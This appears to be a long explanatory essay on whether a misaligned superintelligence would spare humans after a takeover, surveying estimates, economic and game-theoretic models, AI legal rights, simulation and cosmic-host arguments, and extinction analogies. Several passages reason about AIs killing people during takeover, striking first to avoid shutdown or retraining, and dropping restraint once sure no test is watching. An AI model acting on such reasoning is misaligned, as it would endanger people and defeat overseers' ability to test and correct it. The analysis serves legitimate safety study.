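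A superintelligence that cared about people could look after them with a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs around 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight falling on Earth. Growing food would take much more, but still far less than the planet receives. A vast universe therefore reduces how much concern for people the machine must be given, but it must still be given some.

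### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to estimate how likely a superintelligence would be to have that much concern. His *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Redwood published in 2025, assumes that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that badly violate their developers' intentions, have already seized effectively all power. In that case he expected about half of the people then living to die, and he put the probability of literal human extinction at about 25 per cent. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

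Greenblatt agreed with Soares that AIs with no reason to keep humans alive would kill them all, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thought there was about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care slightly because of their training, or someone else might offer them something in return. He estimated that sparing people would delay industrial growth by less than a month, and that the AIs would give up well under a billionth of their eventual resources.

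Greenblatt gave a 20 per cent chance that a small motive to spare humanity would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay would seem a serious loss. They might be racing one another, so that any AI that slowed down to protect people would lose much of its share. Or they might never get round to protecting people, just as people and organisations often fail to do easy things they would mildly like to do. Multiplying the 85 per cent chance that a small motive exists by the 80 per cent chance that it would be enough gives about 70 per cent. Greenblatt raised this a little because the AIs might instead have a large motive, or might not want rapid growth at all.

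He then added deaths from other causes:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

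The total of 50 per cent comes from a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 75 per cent chance of a future in which about 35 per cent of people die. Greenblatt counted it as death if an AI changed someone drastically without their informed consent, but not if it moved them into a computer with their consent. People who count these uploads as deaths would therefore expect a higher toll than he did.

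The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent estimate that a superintelligence would care at least slightly. A reader who accepted the outline of the argument put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, most of it from possible trade with aliens. If that reader is right, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from about 70 per cent to about 10. Both estimates are informed guesses about minds that nobody has built, and the large gap between them shows how little people know about the question.

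### Deaths during a takeover

Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die. If the AIs as a group grew more slowly for a few days, they would lose almost nothing, but one that slowed down alone could lose much of its share to its rivals. Suppose two AIs would otherwise split all resources equally, but stopping to protect people would leave one of them with 40 per cent instead of 50. It would give up a fifth of its resources, so placing a weight of one in a million on protecting people would not change its decision.

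Sparing people during a takeover can also require a large sacrifice when there is only one AI. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of success if it avoids killing people, and a 91 per cent chance if it releases a deadly virus first. Sparing people then means giving up one per cent of everything it hopes to gain, so it would have to value human survival at more than a hundredth of that total. That is ten thousand times the weight that was easily enough to justify a month's delay.

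A fairly weak AI might also make threats and carry them out, and failed takeover attempts could kill many people. But Greenblatt noted that an AI might want to limit the killing to keep human allies for a while. He thought a takeover might kill most people or almost nobody.

Once in control, an AI could risk being gentler, though people might still try to build a rival to it. Soares thought it would be easier to take people apart than to watch them all. Shulman replied that even several superintelligent police officers for each human would not use much more energy than the humans' own bodies, and would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. That is a convincing answer for an AI with slight concern for humans, but one with no concern would choose whichever option used fewer resources.

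### Whether slight concern is likely

Christiano thought an AI could spare humanity without being especially kind. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he observed that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they doubt exist. He expected a mind with messy preferences to care at least slightly, one way or the other, about the civilisation that created it.

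He developed the argument in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a discussion of another essay by Soares. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they care a little about what weaker creatures want. As Soares summarised it, one might therefore start with about a 50 per cent chance that the next such mind will care too. That chance might fall to 10 per cent because human kindness may depend on accidents of evolution, but hardly to 0.1 per cent.

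According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks the accidents matter much more. Humans evolved in small groups, had to trade favours, and understood one another by imagining themselves in each other's place. A machine has no such history, so Yudkowsky thinks the chance that it would be kind is close to zero. Christiano found this unconvincing. If ten accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds may well have had helpful accidents of their own. Language models, for example, learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers reward them for at least seeming kind.

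Soares said that making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that people might survive but called it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone. They compared their position to warning a friend about to drink poison. A doctor might conceivably save the friend's life, but nobody would mention that before shouting "Don't drink that!"

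ManagerBench gives some support to Christiano's view, because even the models most prone to injure workers gave some weight to human harm. Soares could accept this finding without changing his mind, because he doubts that such concern would last in a superintelligence.

### Whether it would be concern for real people

A superintelligence could have many humanlike values without wanting actual people to live well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguished between having only some human values and having all of them but giving them little weight. An AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might work out the best possible day and make everyone repeat it for ever.

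They also expected an AI's other preferences to distort any concern it had for people. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they could, they might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might change us in similar ways.

Even if an AI wanted "free people getting what they want", the result could be bad. The AI might grant every wish up to some limit on energy, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold society to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber us. Yudkowsky and Soares offered these as examples of the many forms slight caring could take, not as predictions.

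Christiano replied that someone who wants to help usually asks. If people tried to help a weaker species that could talk, and its members objected that the help was as bad as murder, most people would try something else. Respecting what others want normally includes leaving them some control over their own lives, and it doesn't require a perfect theory of their interests.

Soares doubted that humans really have this kind of respect. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they wanted, but not if the same $5 could help them develop until they understood friendship. Another participant expected that kindness towards existing creatures would not survive long reflection. An AI that began by caring about humans might come to prefer some idealised version of them and see no reason to keep the originals. Christiano did not believe that humans would abandon 99 per cent of their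 kindness if they had time to think, and someone else argued that a mind with any kindness would avoid changing itself into something cruel. But a mind avoids only the changes that look bad to it at the time, and replacing humans with an idealised version might look like an improvement.

Christiano is right that helpers don't need to know exactly what is good for people if they are willing to ask and to take no for an answer. An AI could therefore treat people well with a considerably wider range of values than Soares suggests. But it would still have to care about what existing people want, and concern for human happiness or for the survival of the species would not be enough. One participant hated factory farming and would spend a large part of their own money to end it, but would not mind a future with no chickens. An AI could similarly want to end human suffering but not mind a future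 with no people.

An AI that acts on slight preferences because doing so takes few resources might act on cruel ones as well as kind ones. A participant in the same exchange asked why an AI that gave a trillionth of its weight to protecting weak agents might not also give a trillionth to watching its enemies suffer, or to having power over others. Christiano accepted that an AI might want things for humans that they would hate. Because sparing humanity would take few resources, an AI is less likely to neglect humans completely, but it might still treat them in ways they would not welcome.

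### When slight concern is too small

An AI that cares slightly about people also won't necessarily spend a small share of its resources on them. A woman who gives a thousandth of her income to charity will give more when her salary rises. But if she would pay £10 to save an old tree in her garden, she may still pay only £10 after inheriting a million, because saving the tree is worth a fixed amount to her.

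The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85 per cent gave a numerical example. Suppose an AI counts killing one human as a loss of 1 and using one star for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. Killing all eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars. The reader thought such an AI would slow its growth to spare them, since eight million stars is a tiny fraction of the universe.

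Ord's figures suggest that the AI would kill everyone to avoid a month's delay. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of its reach. If a galaxy has about 100 billion stars, that is about 300 billion stars a year, or nearly 10,000 a second. The AI values humanity as much as eight million stars, which it would lose in about 14 minutes, so it would spare humanity only if doing so delayed it by less than that. In the inequality, its weight on human survival is only about 4 parts in a thousand trillion of everything it could gain. An AI with the same values that could reach only a few stars would value humanity far more than all of them.

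The result changes if extra stars matter less to an AI the more it has. Suppose every doubling of its stars is worth the same to it, whether from one to two or from a billion to two billion. Losing one part in 60 billion of its stars would then matter about a forty-billionth as much as a doubling. If it valued humanity's survival at even a billionth of a doubling, it would readily wait a month.

Christiano and Greenblatt's argument therefore needs more than a superintelligence that cares a little. Either its concern must grow with its wealth, or its desire for more wealth must level off. Both are common in people, who seldom value ten times the wealth ten times as much. Whether training would produce either in a machine is an open question that deserves more attention than the exact width of a gap in a shell.

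### What survival would preserve

An AI that cared slightly about people might keep them alive in whatever way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt thought that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people alive in shelters would take even less. Storing them as uploads might take only about a trillionth. So an AI that cared just enough to save human lives might boil the oceans while people lived in a shelter, or scan their brains and use the planet for something else.

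Many human goods could survive in a shelter. People could fall in love, tell jokes, play cards and write songs there, and if the AI cured their diseases, they might have longer and more comfortable lives than people have now. They would lose the forests, the sea and most other animals, and any art or play that depends on them. If uploads are conscious, they might enjoy convincing copies of all these things, but some people would regard being scanned as dying.

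An AI that cared only about keeping people alive could keep them permanently asleep, since sleeping people need less space and cause less trouble. Friendships and art would last only if the AI also cared about people's lives going well, or at least about what they ask for.

Survivors would also lose control of their future. They could not overrule the AI if it changed its mind, and they might never be able to leave. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that it would be a tragedy for humanity to end up in "a terrarium" when it could have filled the stars with love and laughter. Soares cared so much about that larger future that he had spent little time on whether some people might survive in an alien zoo. Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He also argued that nobody should tell them they will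 almost certainly die unless it is true.

If the AI's concern did grow with its resources, it might spare humanity without confining people. Shulman thought people could have advanced technology and a small share of the universe while the AI gave up little. A billionth of the galaxies Ord counted is 20 galaxies, with perhaps two trillion stars. Humanity could live there on a far larger scale than it ever has, for as long as the AI allowed it.

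## Whether trade, rivals or uncertainty would give it reasons to spare humans

A superintelligence that gives people no weight might still look after them if it gains something by doing so. A farmer who cares nothing for his hens still feeds and protects them because he sells their eggs, but he has no reason to keep hens that stop laying. Bostrom saw the same danger, that the protection would end when the benefit did, in "relying on instrumental values as a guarantor of safe conduct" by a superintelligence.

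### A machine that wants what people make

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, is more hopeful. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) describes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it.

He began with a machine that a government can still punish. Stealing gains the machine more than buying, unless the government then takes the zinc back and cuts off its electricity. So the machine buys, provided it believes the threat. It will believe the threat only if punishing a theft would hurt people less than tolerating it.

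Thompson then made the machine too strong to punish, but gave it equally strong rivals elsewhere. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory. It may therefore do better by "skimming", which means taking only as much as people will tolerate without leaving. Let S be what it gets in a year by taking everything, T what it gets by skimming, and s what it gets in each later year once people have left. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. Skimming is at least as good as stealing when

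T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the machine skims as long as δ is at least 0.5, so it doesn't have to be very patient.

This result holds only if people have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumed that the rival takes less, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent. A benevolent rival would help, but then one of the machines is no longer indifferent. People also have to be able to take their livelihoods with them, which is easier for a programmer than for a miner.

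In the next model people can't leave, because one machine dominates or the machines collude. Thompson thought such a machine would tax people instead of robbing them. If it took everything, people would have little reason to produce more, and the machine would be poorer in later years. The condition is the same as before, with T now standing for the tax. Thompson expected a superintelligence to meet it easily, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He warned that designers who give AIs short-term preferences to make them safe might instead make them more inclined to plunder.

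Thompson acknowledged that taxation of this kind could amount to slavery. A patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that increased their output. By the same reasoning, it would let them have music and friendship only if these did not make them worse miners.

Thompson's last machine gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many machines have insecure claims to the same zinc. He borrowed this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If people mine a large surplus, the machine steals it, so they mine only what they need to live, which leaves too little to be worth stealing. To get more, the machine has to pay for zinc before people mine it. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 to the machine, and it could earn 40 by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay as long as waiting for delivery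 reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth.

People wouldn't have to organise a strike to withhold zinc from the machine. Anyone who mined a surplus would lose it, so each miner would have a private reason not to produce one. The machine can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, but it may be able to mine the zinc itself.

### When the machine can do the work itself

All of these bargains assume that people make something the machine wants and can't make itself with fewer resources. Thompson defended this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. But as the case of working horses showed, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a worker's output is worth enough to support the worker.

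Suppose the machine can replace the miners with robots after it has taken everything. Its later income, s, then depends on how good the robots are. With S and T still at 100 and 60, the condition gives these results:

| Yearly income after taking everything | Lowest δ at which the machine prefers to tax people |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 55 | 0.89 |
| 60 or more | None |

Once robots bring in as much as the tax did, no amount of patience protects people. Patience may even make things worse, because a short-sighted machine might not bother to build robots that take twenty years to pay for themselves, but a patient one would.

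Thompson concluded that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine is short-sighted. A patient machine that no longer needs human workers is a counterexample. Thompson briefly considered a self-sufficient machine and thought it would have little reason to steal. If its industry harmed people as a side effect, they might pay it to do less harm, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. But people can't pay a machine that wants nothing they have, and if it wants something of theirs, such as their land, it could take it without trading.

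The models are more useful for the years before machines can run mines, chip factories and power stations by themselves, when even an indifferent machine would have good reason to keep human workers alive.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argued that this comparison underrates ants, which could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as clearing blocked pipes, cleaning the outsides of tall buildings and looking for leaks inside walls. Stealing from ants wouldn't get this work done, since we could take only some dirt and a few crumbs.

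Grace estimated a wage for ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so $5 might tempt them away from foraging. A colony that strips a small carcass in three weeks carries off about 70 grams a day. She guessed that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the colony could keep the cafeteria floor clean for $5, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

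According to Grace, we don't trade with ants because we can't explain a deal to them, and they may not be able to remember or keep a promise. A superintelligence could explain a deal to us, and we could keep our side of it. So the comparison with ants gives no reason to think a large gap in power rules out trade.

Grace's comparison with ants doesn't show that trade between humans and AIs would last. Ants are attractive workers because they can do things that people can't. Grace conceded that AIs would probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that we would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. She wondered whether an AI that worked out how to talk to ants would want to trade with them for longer than with us.

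People can also use creatures without making a deal with them. Farmers, for example, have used ants to control pests since about AD 400. A superintelligence might similarly get what it wanted from people by changing their surroundings.

Grace thought that even unskilled creatures can offer to get out of the way. If we could tell the ants in a kitchen that we would put honey in the garden in return for their leaving, both sides would gain. Humans could make a similar deal with a superintelligence that wanted their land. But the deal would only save the machine the trouble of removing people by force, which shrinks as the machine gets stronger. People would also need somewhere to go, and if the machine later wanted that place too, they would have nothing left to offer.

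### Legal rights for AIs

Most trade between strangers relies on courts, which currently don't enforce an AI's contracts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) proposed letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. They proposed this to protect humans, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

At present an AI belongs to a company, which has good reason to switch it off or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and each side has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein illustrated this with invented payoffs:

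| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a peace treaty wouldn't solve it, because the winner of a war would leave no court able to enforce the treaty. Salib and Goldstein also doubted that a right not to be switched off would help much, because it would give the AI something only by taking something from people, who might later withdraw the right.

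However, a court can enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

The calculation treats a deal in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein wrote that if later deals counted for less, the two sides would generally need more of them. But if each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, all possible future deals are worth only 3,000 in total, and attacking is still better. Peace is better only if the drop in value from one deal to the next is under 0.06 per cent. That is likely if the two sides make thousands of deals a day, and much less likely if they make a few a year.

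Trust matters too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, each does better by keeping the peace unless the chance that the other will attack is above about 83 per cent. If trade is worth only 5,001, a chance of 0.1 per cent is enough to justify striking first. Salib and Goldstein thought legal rights could help by showing AIs that people intended to keep trading.

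They also cited evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups of humans couldn't easily do without one another's work, and an AI might learn to do without ours.

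Salib and Goldstein said that their argument fails if humans run out of useful work, and that whether they do depends on what the AI is short of. They imagined an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it might pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, every person it employs uses energy it needs, and it would do better to let people "starve in the dark". They hoped that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem by building fusion reactors. Even then, it would hire people only if a robot needed more than a trivially cheap chip to do the same job.

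#### Whether rights would make AIs more dangerous

One objection to giving an AI property rights is that it could buy weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein replied that, in their model, an AI without rights will almost certainly attack if it is strong enough to threaten people but not to defeat them easily. Giving it rights therefore can't make a conflict much more likely, and at worst delays one. They added that courts can fine an AI only if it has something to lose.

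But a delay might favour the AI, because people who could win a conflict this year might lose one in ten years, after the AI had grown richer. Because of this kind of risk, Salib and Goldstein opposed giving AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce those limits against a wealthy AI.

Their own example of a war over resources shows how strength changes the bargain. If war would destroy 20 per cent of everything and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer to split everything equally. But if the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 per cent, it could expect about 98 per cent from fighting, and people could keep at most about 2 per cent by negotiating. That share shrinks towards zero as the AI's victory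 becomes more certain and the war less destructive.

People could try to make an AI's victory more destructive. Salib and Goldstein mentioned a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. But a superintelligence might find a way to disable the system first, and people would have to live beside it in the meantime. Salib and Goldstein thought that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win while losing almost nothing: "We are dead either way." Their proposal is therefore a better answer to AIs that could do great damage but might still lose than to a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

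### A reputation for decency

If a superintelligence has rivals, it might treat people well to impress those rivals. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec called reputation "a ponderous force" among the Exes, his term for former humans and former companies in space. He argued that a reputation for decency would be valuable to them. A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember how billions of others had behaved, much as a credit bureau does. Cheats would struggle to find partners for exchanges and joint ventures, and since the Exes would be immortal, a cheat's bad reputation might last forever.

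This is a good reason to keep promises to other Exes. It is a weaker reason to be kind to anyone who has nothing to offer, because the partners Moravec had in mind want to know whether an Ex will cheat them. A butcher's treatment of pigs doesn't harm his reputation among his customers. Moravec didn't suggest that anyone would refuse to trade with Exes that had eaten weaker neighbours. He thought some humans might arrange good terms before another mind absorbed them, like students meeting company recruiters, but humans without useful skills would have nothing to bargain with.

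Reputation would protect the powerless if Exes judged one another by how they treated the weak. People sometimes do this. An employer may turn down an applicant who charmed the interviewer but was rude to the receptionist, because the rudeness suggests how the applicant will behave when there is nothing to gain. Exes would have a reason to do the same, since any of them might fall behind and be at the mercy of the others.

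But the receptionist test works only because most applicants are polite. If nearly every successful Ex had taken resources from humans, the others would learn little from seeing one more do so. They might also see humans as we see pigs, and not take an Ex's treatment of humans as a guide to how it would treat them. A singleton would have no reason to impress peers unless it suspected that some existed out of sight.

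### Whether the machine might be in a simulation

In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence may see a significant chance that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. He added that this might give it various instrumental reasons, depending on which kinds of simulation it thought most likely. He didn't say that these would be reasons to treat people well.

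Someone who wanted to know whether a new machine was safe might test its character by putting it in a simulated world full of helpless people and watching what it did. If the machine couldn't tell the test from reality, it would have a reason to spare people in both.

It might not need to think a test very likely. Let p be the chance that someone is testing whether it spares people, L the share of everything it hopes to gain that it would lose by failing, and c the share it gives up by sparing them. It should spare them when

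pL > c.

Suppose a superintelligence would lose everything by failing such a test. If sparing people would only delay its settling of the universe by a month, c is about one in 60 billion, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of a test is enough reason to spare them. If sparing people during a takeover would reduce its chance of success by one percentage point, the chance of a test must exceed one in a hundred. Suspicion of a test would therefore protect people better after a takeover than during one.

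The machine also has to consider testers who want the opposite: machines that pursue their goals without distraction. Such a tester might switch off any machine that stops to help. If q is the chance of such a tester, and the penalty is the same, the condition becomes (p − q)L > c. When the two kinds of tester are equally likely, the two risks cancel out. Testers who punish ruthlessness may be more likely, because anyone who builds powerful machines has more to fear from a ruthless one than from a considerate one. But a machine that knew nothing about its simulators couldn't be sure what they wanted.

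The machine might also lose very little by failing a test. If it cares only about real paperclips, and a simulated world contains none, then its choices affect its goal only if its world is real, so it may as well act as if it is. Testers could change this by making real paperclips for machines that pass, but the machine would have to guess that they were offering this and believe that they would follow through.

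A superintelligence might also work out whether it was being tested, since it would presumably be even better at this than today's AI systems. If it became confident that nobody was watching, it would lose its reason for restraint.

### Stronger minds elsewhere

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft written as a series of notes, Bostrom (2024) considered a wider range of powerful observers. He used "cosmic host" to mean the being or group of beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. It might consist of simulators, civilisations that span galaxies, other superintelligences or a god. He thought that a host probably exists because there are several ways one could exist. We might be in a simulation, the universe might be infinite or large enough to contain many advanced civilisations, or there might be other universes.

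The members of a host might have norms of behaviour, as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom argued that humans have moral and prudential reasons to respect such norms and to build a superintelligence that would be a "good cosmic citizen". He expected superintelligences to follow the norms as far as was prudent. He noted that moral reasons might move only those with moral motives, so an indifferent machine would have only prudential reasons to comply.

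A machine might one day meet members of the host and have to account for its past conduct. Bostrom suggested that they could influence it even if they never met. Suppose a paperclip maker cares about paperclips everywhere, including in galaxies it can't reach. A civilisation in one of those galaxies might make some paperclips if it predicts that machines like this one spare weaker minds. If the paperclip maker works this out, it has a reason to spare them. Each side would have to predict the other's behaviour without exchanging messages, which would be hard even for superintelligences.

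*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an online response, argued that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. These assumptions matter because the machine has to guess the norms before it can follow them.

The norms might not favour humans in any case. Bostrom warned people against focusing only on the welfare of their own species. He suggested that the host might care most about whether a newcomer is cooperative and how many resources it wants. He also considered a host made up mainly of AIs that had not turned out as their makers intended. If such AIs generally ended up with the same goal, the host might prefer that our AI end up with it too. Hosts like these might not object to a machine that had pushed its makers aside.

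Bostrom also noted that some prudential reasons for following moral norms depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have. He was writing about humanity's future, but the point applies at least as well to a superintelligence. It might start out cautious, explore for a million years without finding anyone, and decide that it no longer needed to be careful.

How much the machine wants also affects how cautious it will be. Bostrom observed that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A machine with similar preferences would gain little by taking Earth from its inhabitants and could lose a great deal if someone stronger objected. Bostrom thought it might be technically easier to give a superintelligence a goal that limited resources can satisfy than to align it fully with what humans want. Such a machine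 could still be indifferent to people, but even a small suspicion that someone stronger existed might lead it to leave them alone.

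## What colonial contact and the displacement of species show

Nobody has watched a superintelligence meet a weaker mind, so people look for evidence in past meetings between unequal species and societies. These cases can be evidence of the stronger side's power, meaning what it was able to do, or of its motive, meaning what it wanted and was willing to spare. Bostrom's argument needs a machine that can take what people live on and has goals that lead it to do so. Evidence about power alone can show that people would be unable to stop the machine, but not how it would treat them.

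### Moravec's marsupials

In the passage that Joy quoted, Moravec wrote that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America, which was once separated from North America by sea. He described its mammals as marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents, placental mammals moved south. Moravec thought their slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems let them eliminate almost all the marsupials in a few thousand years.

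Recent work contradicts most of this. Many of South America's native mammals were not marsupials. The nearest equivalents of deer were hoofed placentals, and Buckley (2015) noted in *Ancient collagen reveals evolutionary history of the endemic South American 'ungulates'* that two groups of them lasted until about the end of the last ice age. By then the continents had been joined for more than two million years.

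The two sets of animals didn't meet suddenly either. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, gathered 325 records of animals and plants spreading from one continent to the other. The crossings began about 23 million years ago and became continuous about 15 million years ago, long before the isthmus closed about 3 million years ago.

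Northern mammals became far more successful in the south than southern mammals did in the north. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, using nearly 20,000 fossil finds. Mammals crossed at about the same rate in both directions, and the northern immigrants did not diversify significantly faster in their new home than the southern ones did in theirs. The difference arose because South America lost a larger share of its native genera, which are groups of closely related species. Between the late Miocene and the Pliocene, which ended 2.6 million years ago, the number of native genera fell by 52 per cent in South America and 25 per cent in North America. The number of immigrant genera in South America quadrupled after that, so much of the loss came before the newcomers were numerous.

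Most of these fossils come from the southern part of the continent, where the climate was growing cooler and drier. A meteorite also struck the Pampas about 3.3 million years ago, shortly before 37 per cent of the genera there died out. Carrillo and colleagues did not rule out the newcomers as a cause, since native hoofed animals had never faced placental predators. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo said that the newcomers might also have brought diseases, but that the old account of southern mammals as less competitive was oversimplified.

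Moravec's pouched tigers were the sparassodonts, close relatives of marsupials that ranged from the size of a rat to more than 200 kilograms. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, found that about 17 million years ago sparassodont species began to die out faster than new ones formed. Their supposed rivals, the placental carnivores, reached South America between 9 and 3 million years ago. Sparassodonts died out faster when there were fewer kinds of prey, but the variety of rival predators had no detectable effect on how fast they disappeared.

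One of the last sparassodonts had sabre teeth, as did some of the northern cats, so its disappearance became a textbook case of one species replacing another. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates the animals lived in. One of the two northern species preferred different conditions. The other could have lived in a similar climate, but nobody has found its fossils in Argentina, the only place where the sparassodont is known. The comparison uses only 28 fossil records, so it shows a lack of evidence for competition more than an absence of competition.

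Some southern mammals also did well in the north. Smithsonian magazine lists armadillos, porcupines and possums among those that made the journey, and possums are marsupials.

This evidence casts doubt on Moravec's general rule about superior competitors, but it doesn't affect his economic argument. The rule would be true by definition if "superior" meant "whichever species survives", but then nobody could use it to predict anything.

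### When newcomers do cause extinctions

Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018) write in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* that the great migrations in the fossil record caused few, if any, extinctions through competition. A likely reason is that species face trade-offs. A plant that puts its energy into crowding out its neighbours has less left for making seeds, so a weaker competitor can survive by spreading faster.

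Suppose a meadow has many sites, each with room for one plant. A strong plant takes over any site where its seeds land, and a weak plant can hold only the sites that the strong one hasn't reached. Let p₁ be the share of sites the strong plant holds, c₁ and c₂ the rates at which the strong and weak plants spread, and m the rate at which both die. Let h be the rate at which extra seeds of the strong plant arrive from outside, perhaps from gardens. In the model that Catford and colleagues used, the weak plant survives if

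c₂(1 − p₁) > m + c₁p₁ + h

The left side is the rate at which the weak plant gains sites, and the right side is the rate at which it loses them. If c₁ is 0.1, m is 0.05 and no seeds come from outside, the strong plant occupies half the sites. The weak plant then survives if it spreads at a rate above 0.2, twice as fast as the strong one. If gardens add the strong plant's seeds at a rate of 0.05, the strong plant occupies about 71 per cent of the sites and the weak plant needs a rate above 0.58, so a weak plant that spreads at 0.3 would die out because of the added seeds.

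Catford and colleagues simulated 20 species and gave extra seeds to the tenth-best competitor. Between three and seven of the ten weaker species died out, depending on the number of extra seeds. The losses built up gradually, so the invader could doom a species long before that species disappeared.

A superintelligence would be an invader of this kind almost by definition. It could also copy itself faster than people have children, so people would have no obvious advantage. This supports Moravec's argument better than the example of the marsupials does. But the strong plant in the model takes every site it can reach because plants can't do otherwise, so we can't use the model to predict whether a machine would hold back.

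*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions, especially on islands whose animals have nowhere to go. Predators can also cause extinctions quickly. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026) estimated that people last recorded Australia's lost mammals in a place an average of 41 years after cats arrived there and only 4 years after foxes did.

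Sudden disappearances like the one Moravec imagined do happen, but usually because the newcomers eat the native species. A machine would have much less use for human bodies than a fox has for a small marsupial. We can also learn little about motive from foxes, since a fox can't know that it is eating the last of a species and decide to stop. People can, and Australians now control foxes to protect the surviving animals.

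### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Human conquerors are a better test because they could have stopped. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used three of them to argue that a small AI might take over the world with only modest advantages. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro led Spanish expeditions against the Aztec and Inca empires. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports for Portugal around the Indian Ocean, which then carried most of the world's trade.

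| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 men at first | 168 men at first | Usually about 1,000 men |
| Opponents | An empire of several million people | A much bigger empire | Rich states, some with more cannons than he had |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final assault | Some Inca generals | Factions in local conflicts |
| Epidemics | Smallpox during the war | Plague when he arrived | No part in his success |
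| Time taken | About two years to capture the capital | About forty years to complete control | About seven years to take key ports |

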